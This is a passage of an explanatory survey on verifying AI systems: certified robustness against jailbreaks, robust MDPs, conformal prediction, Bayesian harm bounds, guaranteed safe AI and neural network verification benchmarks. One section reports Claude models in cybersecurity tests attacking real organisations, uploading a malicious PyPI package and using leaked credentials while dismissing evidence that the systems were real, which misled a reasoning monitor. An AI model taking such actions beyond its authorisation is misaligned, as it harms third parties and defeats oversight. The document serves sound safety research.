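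*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) fills the gaps with synonyms and leaves out copies whose meaning has changed too much. Using GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, it certified an average of 1.58 replaced words for judging the tone of film reviews, 3.51 for sorting news articles and 1.16 for school maths problems. A language model first shortens each text to its most important words, and the certificate covers only the shortened version. The method also multiplies Δ by a stability factor between 0 and 1. A factor below 1 gives a larger radius but relies on an assumption about how the model reacts to synonyms. In separate tests on the open model Vicuna, two standard attacks still succeeded 27 to 41 percent of the time against the full method, whose accuracy without attack was 91 percent on reviews and 84 percent on news.

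Certificates also need checking. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that certifies refusals of harmful requests against about 14 changed tokens, using a vote over copies that each show the model 70 percent of the text. This cannot be right. If a model changes its verdict whenever it sees one particular token, inserting that token changes the verdict in 70 percent of the copies and reverses the vote. The theorem requires the leading verdict to be ahead by more than 1 − 2ρ, where ρ is the share of copies without a changed token, but the proof arrives at 2 − 2ρ. For a single changed token, ρ is 0.3, so the proof requires a lead of more than 1.4, and no lead can exceed 1.

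SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a vote on the responses. Its original guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters of the attack text have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two 7-billion-weight models and found that the attack success rate falls gradually as more characters change. On one fitted curve, attacks still work about 10 percent of the time after ten changes, and the rate levels off near 4 percent. Their replacement guarantee uses such curves, so it applies to attacks like those they measured, but not to prompts designed to survive random changes.

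The original Gaussian method can be used on models that also accept images. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, added noise to the image, kept the text fixed, and had a second model judge each response from LLaVA 1.6 as harmful or harmless. They certified that the majority verdict stays the same under small changes to the image. With 100 noisy copies of the image, the average certified radius was about half that with 10,000, and the share of prompts certified at a given radius fell by about 15 percent. Checking 100 copies took 2.8 seconds on four large GPUs, compared with about 1.6 seconds for an ordinary response.

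The proof holds even if the judge makes mistakes, as long as the judge is wrong less than half the time and equally often in both directions. However, even with a certified majority of "harmless", almost half of the individual responses can be harmful at the edge of the radius. A system that generates a single response without voting does not have the certified property.

Separate certificates for the photo and the message do not cover a customer who changes both. Suppose 80 percent of noisy copies get the right verdict, and the worst permitted change lowers this to 55 percent for the message or 56 percent for the photo. Either change alone leaves a majority, but applying one bound after the other guarantees only 28 percent. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for the combined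 worst case and uses it to certify a safety filter for memes in which the text and the image are harmless separately but hateful together. An earlier type of method, which shows the filter random parts of the text and image, certified none of these examples.

Their filter raises an alarm when the share of noisy copies judged unsafe exceeds a threshold τ well below one half. For changes to the image alone, the radius becomes σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.1 increases the radius from 1.16 to 1.80. The lower threshold makes the filter harder to evade, but the filter also flags any harmless post if more than 10 percent of its noisy copies are judged unsafe.

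All these certificates concern a label or a verdict. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that certifying text generation and instruction-following from end to end remains difficult, and that current guarantees largely exclude attacks on them. A certificate for replaced words also compares only messages of the same length, so for the refund agent it does not apply when a customer writes "one hundred and forty dollars" instead of "$140".

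## Uncertainty about the environment and the requirement

Every step in the refund chain had a known probability, and engineers choose the noise in randomized smoothing. But a real shop usually has to estimate how often its agent overpays. It also can't know what customers will write next year, and it may not have decided exactly what the $100 rule means.

### Probabilities known only within a range

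Suppose the shop knows only that the agent overpays on between 0.0005 and 0.002 of its readings. The probability of asking a question stays at 0.299, and the probability of paying correctly makes up the rest. The risk per case is the overpayment probability divided by 0.7309, so it lies between about 0.0007 and 0.0027. With the exact figure of 0.001, engineers could prove that the risk was below 0.002, but with this range they can neither prove nor refute it.

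The shop can also plan for a known risk, but this range only puts the expected number of overpayments between 68 and 274 in 100,000 cases, without indicating which number is more likely. Taking the midpoint would add an unjustified assumption.

An interval Markov decision process gives a range for each transition probability. It is the simplest kind of robust Markov decision process, a class of models that allows any set of possible probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes the calculation as a game against an imaginary opponent, "nature", who picks the worst values allowed. Each round of robust value iteration first finds these worst values, then proceeds as in ordinary value iteration. PRISM and Storm both support this method.

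For intervals, the worst probabilities are easy to find. Suppose that from Read, the agent overpays with probability 0.0005 to 0.002, asks a question with probability 0.25 to 0.35, and pays correctly with probability 0.6 to 0.75. The program starts with the three lower limits, which add up to 0.8505. It then adds the remaining 0.1495, raising the most dangerous next state to its upper limit before moving to the next. This raises Overpaid to 0.002 and Ask to 0.35, which leaves Paid correctly at 0.648. The worst-case risk is 0.002 / (1 − 0.35 × 0.9), or about 0.0029.

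These values could stay fixed or change at every step. Suilen and colleagues report that the worst case is the same either way when the ranges are independent of each other. The bound therefore also covers an agent whose overpayment rate drifts during the day, as long as the rate stays within its range.

The ranges usually come from data. If the shop counts ten overpayments in 10,000 readings, a standard 95 percent interval runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) explains how to construct such intervals so that they are all correct at once with a chosen probability. To keep the probability that any interval is wrong to at most δ, engineers divide δ among all the transitions. A step that nobody has observed gets the range from 0 to 1.

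Treating every range as independent wastes information. Suppose ten steps can fail because of the same faulty database lookup, and each has run 300 times without failing. If engineers bound each step's failure probability separately, with 95 percent confidence overall, each bound is about 1.8 percent. If they know that all ten steps share one failure probability, they can pool the 3,000 runs and get a bound of 0.1 percent. Schnitzer and colleagues extend this to steps that depend on shared quantities in different ways, such as a rover whose radio contact at each position depends on the same two channels. The exact worst case is then very hard to compute, so they solve looser versions of the problem that still give sound bounds.

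A range that includes zero causes a different problem, because it leaves open whether the step can happen at all. Suppose staff answer a pending request with a probability between 0 and 0.1 each hour. If the true value is fixed and positive, every customer gets a decision with probability 1, but if it is zero, no customer waiting for staff ever gets one. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that with such ranges, checking general temporal properties becomes a game, which needs a special kind of automaton. Many earlier methods assume that engineers know which steps are possible.

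### When the customers change

Intervals learned from last month's logs are valid for last month's customers. The total variation distance measures how far a new distribution has moved from the old one. It is the largest difference between the probabilities the two give to the same set of messages.

If a test customer's message makes the agent overpay with probability p and the distance is δ, a future customer's message does so with probability at most p + δ. The same bound holds for an agent that answers at random. With p = 0.001 and δ = 0.02, the bound is 0.021, so in 100,000 conversations the shop would have to allow for an expected 2,100 overpayments instead of 100.

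This can happen if, for example, a new complaint template accounts for 2 percent of messages and triggers an overpayment every time. Even an agent that never failed on the old messages would then have a bound of 0.02.

The shop also can't easily measure δ. Long messages are almost all unique, so two samples from the same customers share hardly any, and comparing them directly would put the distance near 1. A different assumption can give a better bound. If no kind of message becomes more than three times as common as before, the failure probability at most triples, to 0.003. But this assumption rules out new kinds of message, which are the main worry.

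### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the late 1990s, adds a guarantee to any predictor without inspecting it. It returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent.

For the shop's photo classifier, engineers set aside 999 labeled photos. They score each photo, for example by one minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label, so a high score means a bad prediction. They use the 950th smallest score as a threshold. For a new photo, the system returns every label whose score is at or below the threshold, which may be "damaged", "intact", both or neither.

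The proof requires only that the 1,000 photos, including the new one, are exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. The new photo's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it is among the 950 smallest with probability at least 95 percent. When it is, the set contains the correct label. This guarantee holds however bad the classifier is, but a useless classifier produces sets that often contain both labels.

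The 95 percent is an average over all photos. If nine in ten photos show lamps, the method could be right on 99 percent of those and 59 percent of the rest. Errors can also be more common when the set contains only one label. If half of all photos get both labels, those sets always include the correct one, so every error falls in the other half, where one in ten verdicts may be wrong. A shop that pays out automatically whenever the set contains only "damaged" therefore can't assume that 95 percent of these payments are correct.

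Guaranteeing a very small error rate takes as much data here as it does in testing. For an error rate of one in a million, at least 999,999 labelled examples are needed. With fewer, the prediction set has to include every label. Distribution shift breaks exchangeability too. If the new photo comes from a distribution at distance δ from the old one, coverage can fall by δ. A shift of 0.02, for example, can reduce coverage from 95 to 93 percent.

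### Networks with uncertain weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. Training starts with a prior distribution and updates it with data to get the posterior. To make a prediction, the network averages the outputs for many sets of weights drawn from the posterior. If these outputs differ widely, the prediction is highly uncertain.

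Verifying a Bayesian neural network can mean finding the probability that, with weights drawn from the posterior, it has the required property for every input in some region. Wicker, Laurenti, Patane and Kwiatkowska (2020) choose ranges of weights and use an ordinary verifier to prove the property for all weights in each range. The posterior probability of the proven ranges is a lower bound on the probability that the property holds.

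For example, a network with one weight w outputs w × x, where the input x lies between 0 and 1.2, and the output must not exceed 1.5. The posterior for w is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. For any w from 0.8 to 1.2, the output is at most 1.44, so every weight in that range meets the requirement. The range contains 95.4 percent of the posterior probability, which gives a lower bound on the probability that the network meets the requirement. The exact probability is 99.4 percent, because the requirement holds whenever w is at most 1.25. Adding more ranges brings the bound closer to this value.

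This becomes much harder with more weights. For 100 independent weights, the range within two standard deviations of every mean contains only about 1 percent of the probability. Wider ranges contain more, but the verifier is less likely to prove the property for every combination of weights in them.

Even an exact result of 99.4 percent is a probability over the network's weights, so it doesn't mean that the network answers customers correctly 99.4 percent of the time. The result also depends on the prior and on the posterior, which engineers can usually only approximate. All the sampled networks learned from the same data, so they may agree on a wrong label for a kind of photo that the data lacked. Dalrymple and colleagues note that many machine learning methods tend to be confidently wrong in new situations. A model's estimate of its own uncertainty therefore needs checking too. Conformal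 prediction can use such an estimate as its score because its guarantee comes from the labelled examples rather than the model's confidence.

### A Bayesian bound on harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use Bayesian reasoning to bound the probability of harm, under strong assumptions. They propose a guard that considers many theories of how the world works and blocks an action if a plausible theory makes it too dangerous. They compare this to a committee in which one member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that member, whereas acting on the most pessimistic forecast would be safe whoever is right.

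Suppose the refund agent wants to pay a $90 claim, and the harm would be paying a fraudster. The shop has three theories.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud is rare | 90% | 0.1% |
| Fraud is somewhat more common for this product | 8% | 1% |
| An organised group is using this complaint | 2% | 60% |

The average chance of fraud is about 1.4 percent, so a guard that blocks payments when this average exceeds 2 percent would allow this one. The cautious guard ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all likelier ones. If α is 0.05, it drops the third theory and the bound is 1 percent, but if α is 0.01, it keeps that theory and the bound is 60 percent.

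By the theorem, if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set at every step, so the highest forecast in the set is never below the true risk. The proof uses the fact that one divided by the posterior probability of the true theory is a supermartingale, meaning it never rises on average, so the data are unlikely ever to make that posterior probability very small. If the shop began with equal belief in its three theories and wants δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.0167, and with such an α the guard blocks the payment.

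This version allows the observations to depend on each other and their distribution to change, but the true theory must be on the list with a prior above zero. For the refund agent, the list must therefore include a correct theory of how customers behave, including customers who adapt to the guard. The guard also needs the exact posterior, which is rarely possible to compute. Bengio and colleagues list the errors of a learned estimate as an open problem, since the agent might find actions for which the estimated risk is wrong.

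An experiment tested the idea on a small simulated game with ten possible actions, in which a reward above a certain limit causes an explosion. There were 1,024 possible reward rules, all equally likely at first, so a guarantee with δ = 0.05 needs α below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guard rejected almost every action, which prevented explosions but earned little reward. With intermediate values, it did about as well as a guard that uses the average forecast, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. With large values, it usually underestimated the risk of the most dangerous actions. The guarantee holds in the range where the guard was least useful, even though the true reward rule was included among the 1,024 by design.

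### A false assumption about a test environment

None of these methods helps much if everyone takes a false assumption for granted. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four such incidents. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models had to break into a target machine and find a secret piece of text. According to their prompts, they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models broke into the systems of real organisations.

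In verification terms, E, the model of the environment, was wrong. A proof that no outside system could be harmed if the environment was isolated would have been correct but useless, because the real environments were not isolated. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if they had been isolated as intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a separate case at the AI Security Institute had a different cause, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

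The requirement was incomplete as well, since no prompt specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise, because the company shared the fictional target's name and was reachable from the test network. When researchers replayed parts of this run with added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

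In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases. The most serious involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout the run, it repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. At the time, Anthropic considered the three cases closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated.

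By September, Anthropic had changed its view, and it now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. When researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 run to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same tool results without the preceding text, were much more likely to recognise a real system. A better description of E would have prevented the damage, but it would not have corrected the model's tendency to explain away evidence.

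A model's statements about its environment are therefore poor evidence of what that environment is, and sometimes of what the model will do. They can also mislead a monitor. A new type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated.

The tests before release did not reveal the problem either, because none had combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution. In a later simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models acted after stating, this time correctly, that the environment was simulated.

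### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to state such assumptions openly. Their proposal, "guaranteed safe AI", has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a bound showing that the system meets the specification in that world model. The three parts correspond roughly to E, Φ and the proof about S. The main difference is that guaranteed safe AI is more ambitious, since its world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification.

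One ranking of world models runs from level 0, where there is no explicit model, to level 5, where no model is needed because the specification holds in every possible world. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, and a causal model that experts have fully audited is at level 3. The simulator ranks low because it can predict well on average and still be wrong in the situations that matter. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, likewise concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish that a world model is safe to use. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents build a symbolic abstraction alongside the learned model, so that a verifier has something it can analyse.

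Specifications have their own scale, from 0 to 7. The $100 rule would be at level 3, a hand-written formal rule for a limited property. "Never mislead a customer", written in English and interpreted by another AI model, would be at level 2. Level 7 would cover everything people want in every context. Replacing a vague goal with a simple substitute is risky, because a system that optimises for the substitute can satisfy it without achieving the goal. If the shop is unsure whether its limit applies per payment or per customer, it can verify the stricter per-customer reading, because an agent that never pays one customer more than $100 in total without approval also satisfies the limit for single payments. This doesn't work when two readings conflict, as when one requires a quick decision and the other requires waiting for staff.

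Human behaviour is the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating it as nondeterminism instead of assigning probabilities to it. They also want the guarantee to reflect uncertainty about the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a value that still has to be justified, a plan of n steps that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 90 percent for 100 steps and 37 percent for 1,000.

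### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, argues that proofs cannot be about the world itself, but at best about "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations of it". Engineers proved properties of the software on the Perseverance Mars lander, for example, but nobody proved that the spacecraft would land safely or that its computer would not short-circuit. Dickson adds that a useful model would need detailed measurements of the starting conditions. He concludes that nobody will build a provably safe DNA synthesis machine or prove that drones will never harm anyone.

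Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the original proposal, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann accepts that every guarantee is relative to a model, but argues that the model can be sound without being exact. For example, a model that only puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be true without predicting the temperature. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, without simulating a human body. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, as cautious models usually rule out some acceptable cases. It covers only infection, so a DNA sequence that codes for a toxin would need a different test.

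The reply also relies on a monitor that compares observations with the world model during operation and switches to a simpler backup controller if they disagree. The proof then only has to show that the backup can still bring the system to safety after the next few steps, which is easier than proving that the main controller is always safe.

One commenter called it "risible" to claim that sound models could be precise enough to be useful. This objection is serious, but its strength depends on the property. A very loose model is enough for the $100 rule if a guard checks every payment, but a model that allows any customer and any belief can't prove that a system will "never mislead a customer". A guarantee that depends on a model is also a good reason to watch for signs that the model is wrong, so the same commenter was mistaken to think that monitoring would be pointless if there were a real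 guarantee. Another commenter asked how anyone would build a sound model of human psychology, which would be necessary to show that an AI system does not manipulate people.

Ammann largely concedes this in reply, recommending the approach for fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not considering it promising for chatbots, because language is too open-ended for a formal specification of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues had argued more generally that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so accurate models must be possible. But such a model might exist only inside the AI system, in a form that nobody can audit. An AI system could also do harm by trying many things until one worked, which requires much less foresight than proving safety does.

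### How ARIA's programme changed

The largest practical test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple originally directed at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 and aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

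In November 2025, the programme cancelled the second phase of its machine learning work. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the abilities the programme had planned to develop. Ammann's revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) moved the £18 million set aside for the cancelled phase to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann now directs the programme, which runs until the end of 2027.

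The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. Dickson's objection is weakest for software, which engineers can describe exactly. ARIA gives other reasons for the choice, including the growing threat of AI-assisted attacks and the faster feedback from software, so the change is weak evidence about whether the original plan could have worked. The programme still intends to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, but it has not yet shown that a guarantee for a complex physical system can be both sound and useful.

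Under the revised plan, AI would produce much of the modelling and proof work, and a small program would check the proofs. Ammann writes that as proving becomes easier, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to examine carefully. A proof checker would have accepted a proof's starting assumption that Claude had no internet access.

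## Proving properties of neural networks as they grow

Suppose the shop's photo classifier has fixed weights, its engineers know the exact order in which it adds numbers, and everyone agrees on the property it must have. Then nothing about the classifier is random or uncertain, but proving the property may still take longer than anyone can wait. A proof has to cover every photo in some region of the input space, and each added neuron can double the number of cases.

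### A proof about two neurons

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to the result. In the networks that researchers verify, this function is usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so relu(z) = max(0, z). Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons, and the output

y = relu(x) + relu(−x)

The requirement is that y is never more than 1.5. Trying out values of x cannot prove this, because there are infinitely many.

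The simplest method of proof calculates a range for each neuron. Both neurons lie between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but does not prove the requirement, because the ranges do not record that both neurons depend on the same x and therefore cannot both be 1.

Splitting on the sign of x solves the problem. If x is positive or zero, the second neuron is zero and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first neuron is zero and y = −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every x, so y never exceeds 1.

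A neuron is undecided if its weighted sum can be either positive or negative within the region. A decided neuron is easy to handle because it either outputs zero throughout the region or passes on its sum unchanged. Each undecided neuron can be on or off, so k of them have up to 2ᵏ combinations, which is about a billion for 30 neurons and 10⁹⁰ for 300. Many of these combinations cannot occur, such as both neurons being on in the example, but a verifier has to work out which.

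### Bounds made of straight lines

Linear bound propagation replaces the ranges with formulas that still contain the input. If a neuron's sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

relu(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

This is the straight line between the two ends of the ReLU curve. In the example, it gives relu(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and relu(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the program adds these, x cancels out and leaves y ≤ 1, which proves the requirement without splitting.

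Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, but some slopes give much tighter bounds than others. With slope 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, the bound is y ≥ x, which guarantees only y ≥ −1. With equal slopes, the bound is y ≥ 0, which is exact. The α in the name of α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the verification competition, refers to these slopes. The tool adjusts them step by step to tighten the bound, much as training adjusts weights.

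Bounding each neuron with straight lines can be too imprecise to prove a property that is true. Suppose two identical neurons both compute relu(x), and the output is the first minus the second. The output is always zero, but the line above the first neuron and the line below the second give an upper bound of (x + 1)/2 − αx. This bound equals 0.5 at x = 0 for every slope α, so the method cannot prove that the output stays below 0.4. The same problem arises in classifiers, because whether a label can change depends on the difference between two scores that share most of their neurons. In deep networks, the errors also build up from layer to layer. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that such methods can make "stupid mistakes" when their approximations are too coarse, but says they work well in practice.

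### Branch and bound

The leading tools combine bounds with splitting. They first calculate a bound for the whole region. If that bound does not prove the property, they pick an undecided neuron, create one case where it is on and one where it is off, and calculate a new bound for each. The new bounds are tighter because each case adds a condition. The tools drop the cases they have proved and split the others again. In the example with identical neurons, a single split on the sign of x gives exactly zero in both halves.

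The β in α,β-CROWN stands for extra multipliers that add these conditions to the bound calculation, so that a GPU can process many cases at once. When a case has no undecided neurons left, it becomes a linear problem that a program can solve exactly. In exact arithmetic, the search therefore always ends eventually.

A tool can also split each input's range. Halving the ranges of five inputs creates 32 smaller regions, which is manageable. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, and halving all their ranges creates 2³⁰⁷² regions, so for images the tools usually split neurons.

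### Reluplex and the worst case

Exact verification of this kind became widely known in 2017 with Reluplex, a program by Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear inequalities. It treats the sum and the output of each neuron as separate variables that may temporarily be inconsistent, fixes the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a neuron only if the fixes keep failing.

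Its main test was a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, each with 300 neurons and five inputs. At the time, a proof took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. According to Ladner and colleagues, three tools in the 2026 competition answered all 186 questions about these networks within the limit of 116 seconds per question.

The Reluplex paper also argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a proposed violation is quick to check, but a fast method for finding violations in every network would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In these puzzles, one has to make each variable true or false so that every clause, such as "a or b or not c", is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

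1 − relu(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

equals 1 if this clause is true and 0 if it is false. Adding up such expressions gives the number of true clauses. Further neurons rule out values between 0 and 1. For example, a − relu(2a − 1) is zero only if a is exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that can decide whether any input makes all the clauses true, while keeping these extra terms at zero, has solved the puzzle.

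In 2021, Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange fixed some flaws in the proof and showed that the problem is already this hard for networks with a single hidden layer. Verification can therefore be this hard in the worst case even when the network is not deep.

Typical cases can be much easier. One benchmark in the competition consists of 100 networks built from random puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all 100 in 2026.

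### Counting violations and verifying whole-number networks

Calculating a failure probability exactly requires knowing how many inputs violate the property, not just whether any do. Teodora Baluta and colleagues showed in 2019 that this counting is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle. If every clause in the puzzle has only two parts, a program can find one solution quickly, but nobody knows a fast way to count them all.

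Baluta's team therefore settled for an estimate within a chosen factor of the true count, with a chosen level of confidence. Their method adds random conditions, each removing about half the possible inputs, until few violations remain. It then counts those violations and doubles the count once for each condition added. If 12 violations remain after seven conditions, the estimate is 12 × 2⁷, or 1,536. Unlike ordinary sampling, this works even when violations are extremely rare, but it needs many runs of an exact solver. The team applied it to small networks whose weights are all +1 or −1.

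Quantized networks, which calculate with short whole numbers, avoid most of the rounding problems described earlier. But Thomas Henzinger, Mathias Lechner and Đorđe Žikelić proved in 2021 that verifying them exactly is PSPACE-hard. The class PSPACE contains all of NP, and most researchers believe it also contains much harder problems.

This result matters less in practice than it may seem, because it treats the length of the numbers as part of the problem, allowing them to be exponentially longer than the description of the network. If the length is fixed at 8 bits, a violation is still quick to check, so the problem stays in NP. Verification is difficult in practice because rounding after each layer turns straight lines into staircases, which linear bounds only approximate. The same paper introduced techniques that made verification up to a thousand times faster.

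### What the tools achieved in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 competition ranked seven tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, with the same 150-point penalty for wrong answers. α,β-CROWN came first. Kaulen and colleagues report that it settled 2,575 of the regular track's questions, or about 95 percent.

The July 2026 edition ranked 13 tools. α,β-CROWN won again and settled 94 percent of the regular track, but this percentage is not comparable with the earlier one because seven benchmarks had moved there from the extended track. On classifiers that sort small photos into 100 categories, it settled 160 of 200 questions, up from 129. On small transformers, it settled 123, down from 125.

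Vibecheck came second in 2026, when it settled 3,108 questions, 56 fewer than the winner. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. The organisers found no wrong answers from Vibecheck, while NeuralSAT, the runner-up in 2025, had 94.

A perfect benchmark score can be weak evidence that a verification tool is sound. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions in a benchmark on small transformers. But the benchmark's designers had removed questions for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that it may not expose unsound tools. A program that always answered "proved" would also have scored 100 percent. ACT had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

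The scoring has also given points for doubtful proofs. In one 2025 benchmark, the designers hid a counterexample in each of the 50 questions, yet the tool CORA reported 18 proofs and NeuralSAT reported 12. The official scoring gave both tools points for these. An alternative scoring, which tolerated tiny rounding differences in counterexamples, counted all 30 as wrong.

For larger networks and inputs, NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, can use conformal prediction, which gives only probabilistic guarantees. In 2025, NNV reported that the property held for 190 of the 200 questions about the 100-category classifiers. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's answers must conflict with a counterexample. The alternative scoring counted exactly 19 as wrong. Kaulen and colleagues do not say which of NNV's methods produced these answers. Such errors would be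 unsurprising from a method based on random samples, which can easily miss a small set of adversarial images.

Teams know the benchmarks in advance and can tune their tools to them, so ordinary users should expect worse results. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran eight verifiers with default settings on 79 image classifiers to check whether changing each pixel value by up to 3 of 255 brightness levels could change the label. The runs took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time. For ReLU networks that recognise handwritten digits, at least one of the three GPU-based tools settled 2,308 of 2,500 questions, but only 948 were settled by all three. Running several tools is therefore better than relying on the overall winner.

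### Why the number of weights is a poor guide

The table shows how many questions α,β-CROWN settled in 2026 for networks of very different sizes.

| Networks | Weights | Inputs that can vary | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, a photo classifier | 138 million | from one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 of 18 |
| Lattice networks, with a special regular structure | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
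| Classifiers for 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Small image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |

Timeouts were most common on the small transformers and never occurred on the largest network. PyRAT, which came third, proved 15 of the 18 properties of VGG-16. But it settled only 8 of 80 questions about whether a controller network with 275 weights keeps a simulated drone stable across a whole range of positions and speeds.

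The number of undecided neurons matters more. A program called ReluSplitter demonstrates this by rewriting a network so that it computes the same function with more undecided neurons. For example, if a neuron's sum z always lies between 1 and 3, the neuron is decided and simply passes on z. One can replace it with

2 + relu(z − 2) − relu(2 − z)

which also equals z but contains two undecided neurons. In 2025, α,β-CROWN left 49 of 220 questions open on a benchmark made with ReluSplitter. A year later, it solved all 120 questions in the new version.

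The input region largely determines how many neurons are undecided. Some of the questions about VGG-16 allow only one pixel to change, which probably leaves most of its neurons decided. In a benchmark about cameras on indoor robots, α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 questions, but the camera could typically move by only about a hundredth of a millimetre. These results are little help in judging whether the robot recognises a chair from the other side of the room.

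Having few inputs also limits the number of cases. A single layer of 20 neurons with two inputs can produce at most 211 of the roughly one million (2²⁰) combinations of on and off. This is why proofs about every possible situation are feasible for some controllers with two to six inputs but not for networks that process photos.

The difficulty also depends on the property, and the hardest cases tend to be those where it only just holds. In the two-neuron example, simple ranges are enough to prove that y is at most 2, but proving that y is at most 1.5 needs a better method. If the limit were 0.5, trying x = 1 would refute it.

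### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can make verification easier by changing how they train the network. Kai Xiao and colleagues did this in 2019 by adding a penalty for undecided neurons, which made verification 4 to 13 times faster.

A more common approach is certified training. For each training image, the program calculates a bound on the worst result that any small change to the image could cause, and adjusts the weights to improve it. Because simple ranges are so loose, training on this bound alone makes the network too cautious and less accurate. The method behind the six classifiers that Kaulen verified in 2026 therefore minimises a mixture:

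(1 − λ) × error on an attacked image + λ × worst-case error from the ranges

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. The table shows the results for the four classifiers of small photos in ten categories.

| Largest change per pixel value | Network | Correct on unaltered photos | Correct and proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 255 levels | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2 of 255 levels | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
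| 8 of 255 levels | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8 of 255 levels | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

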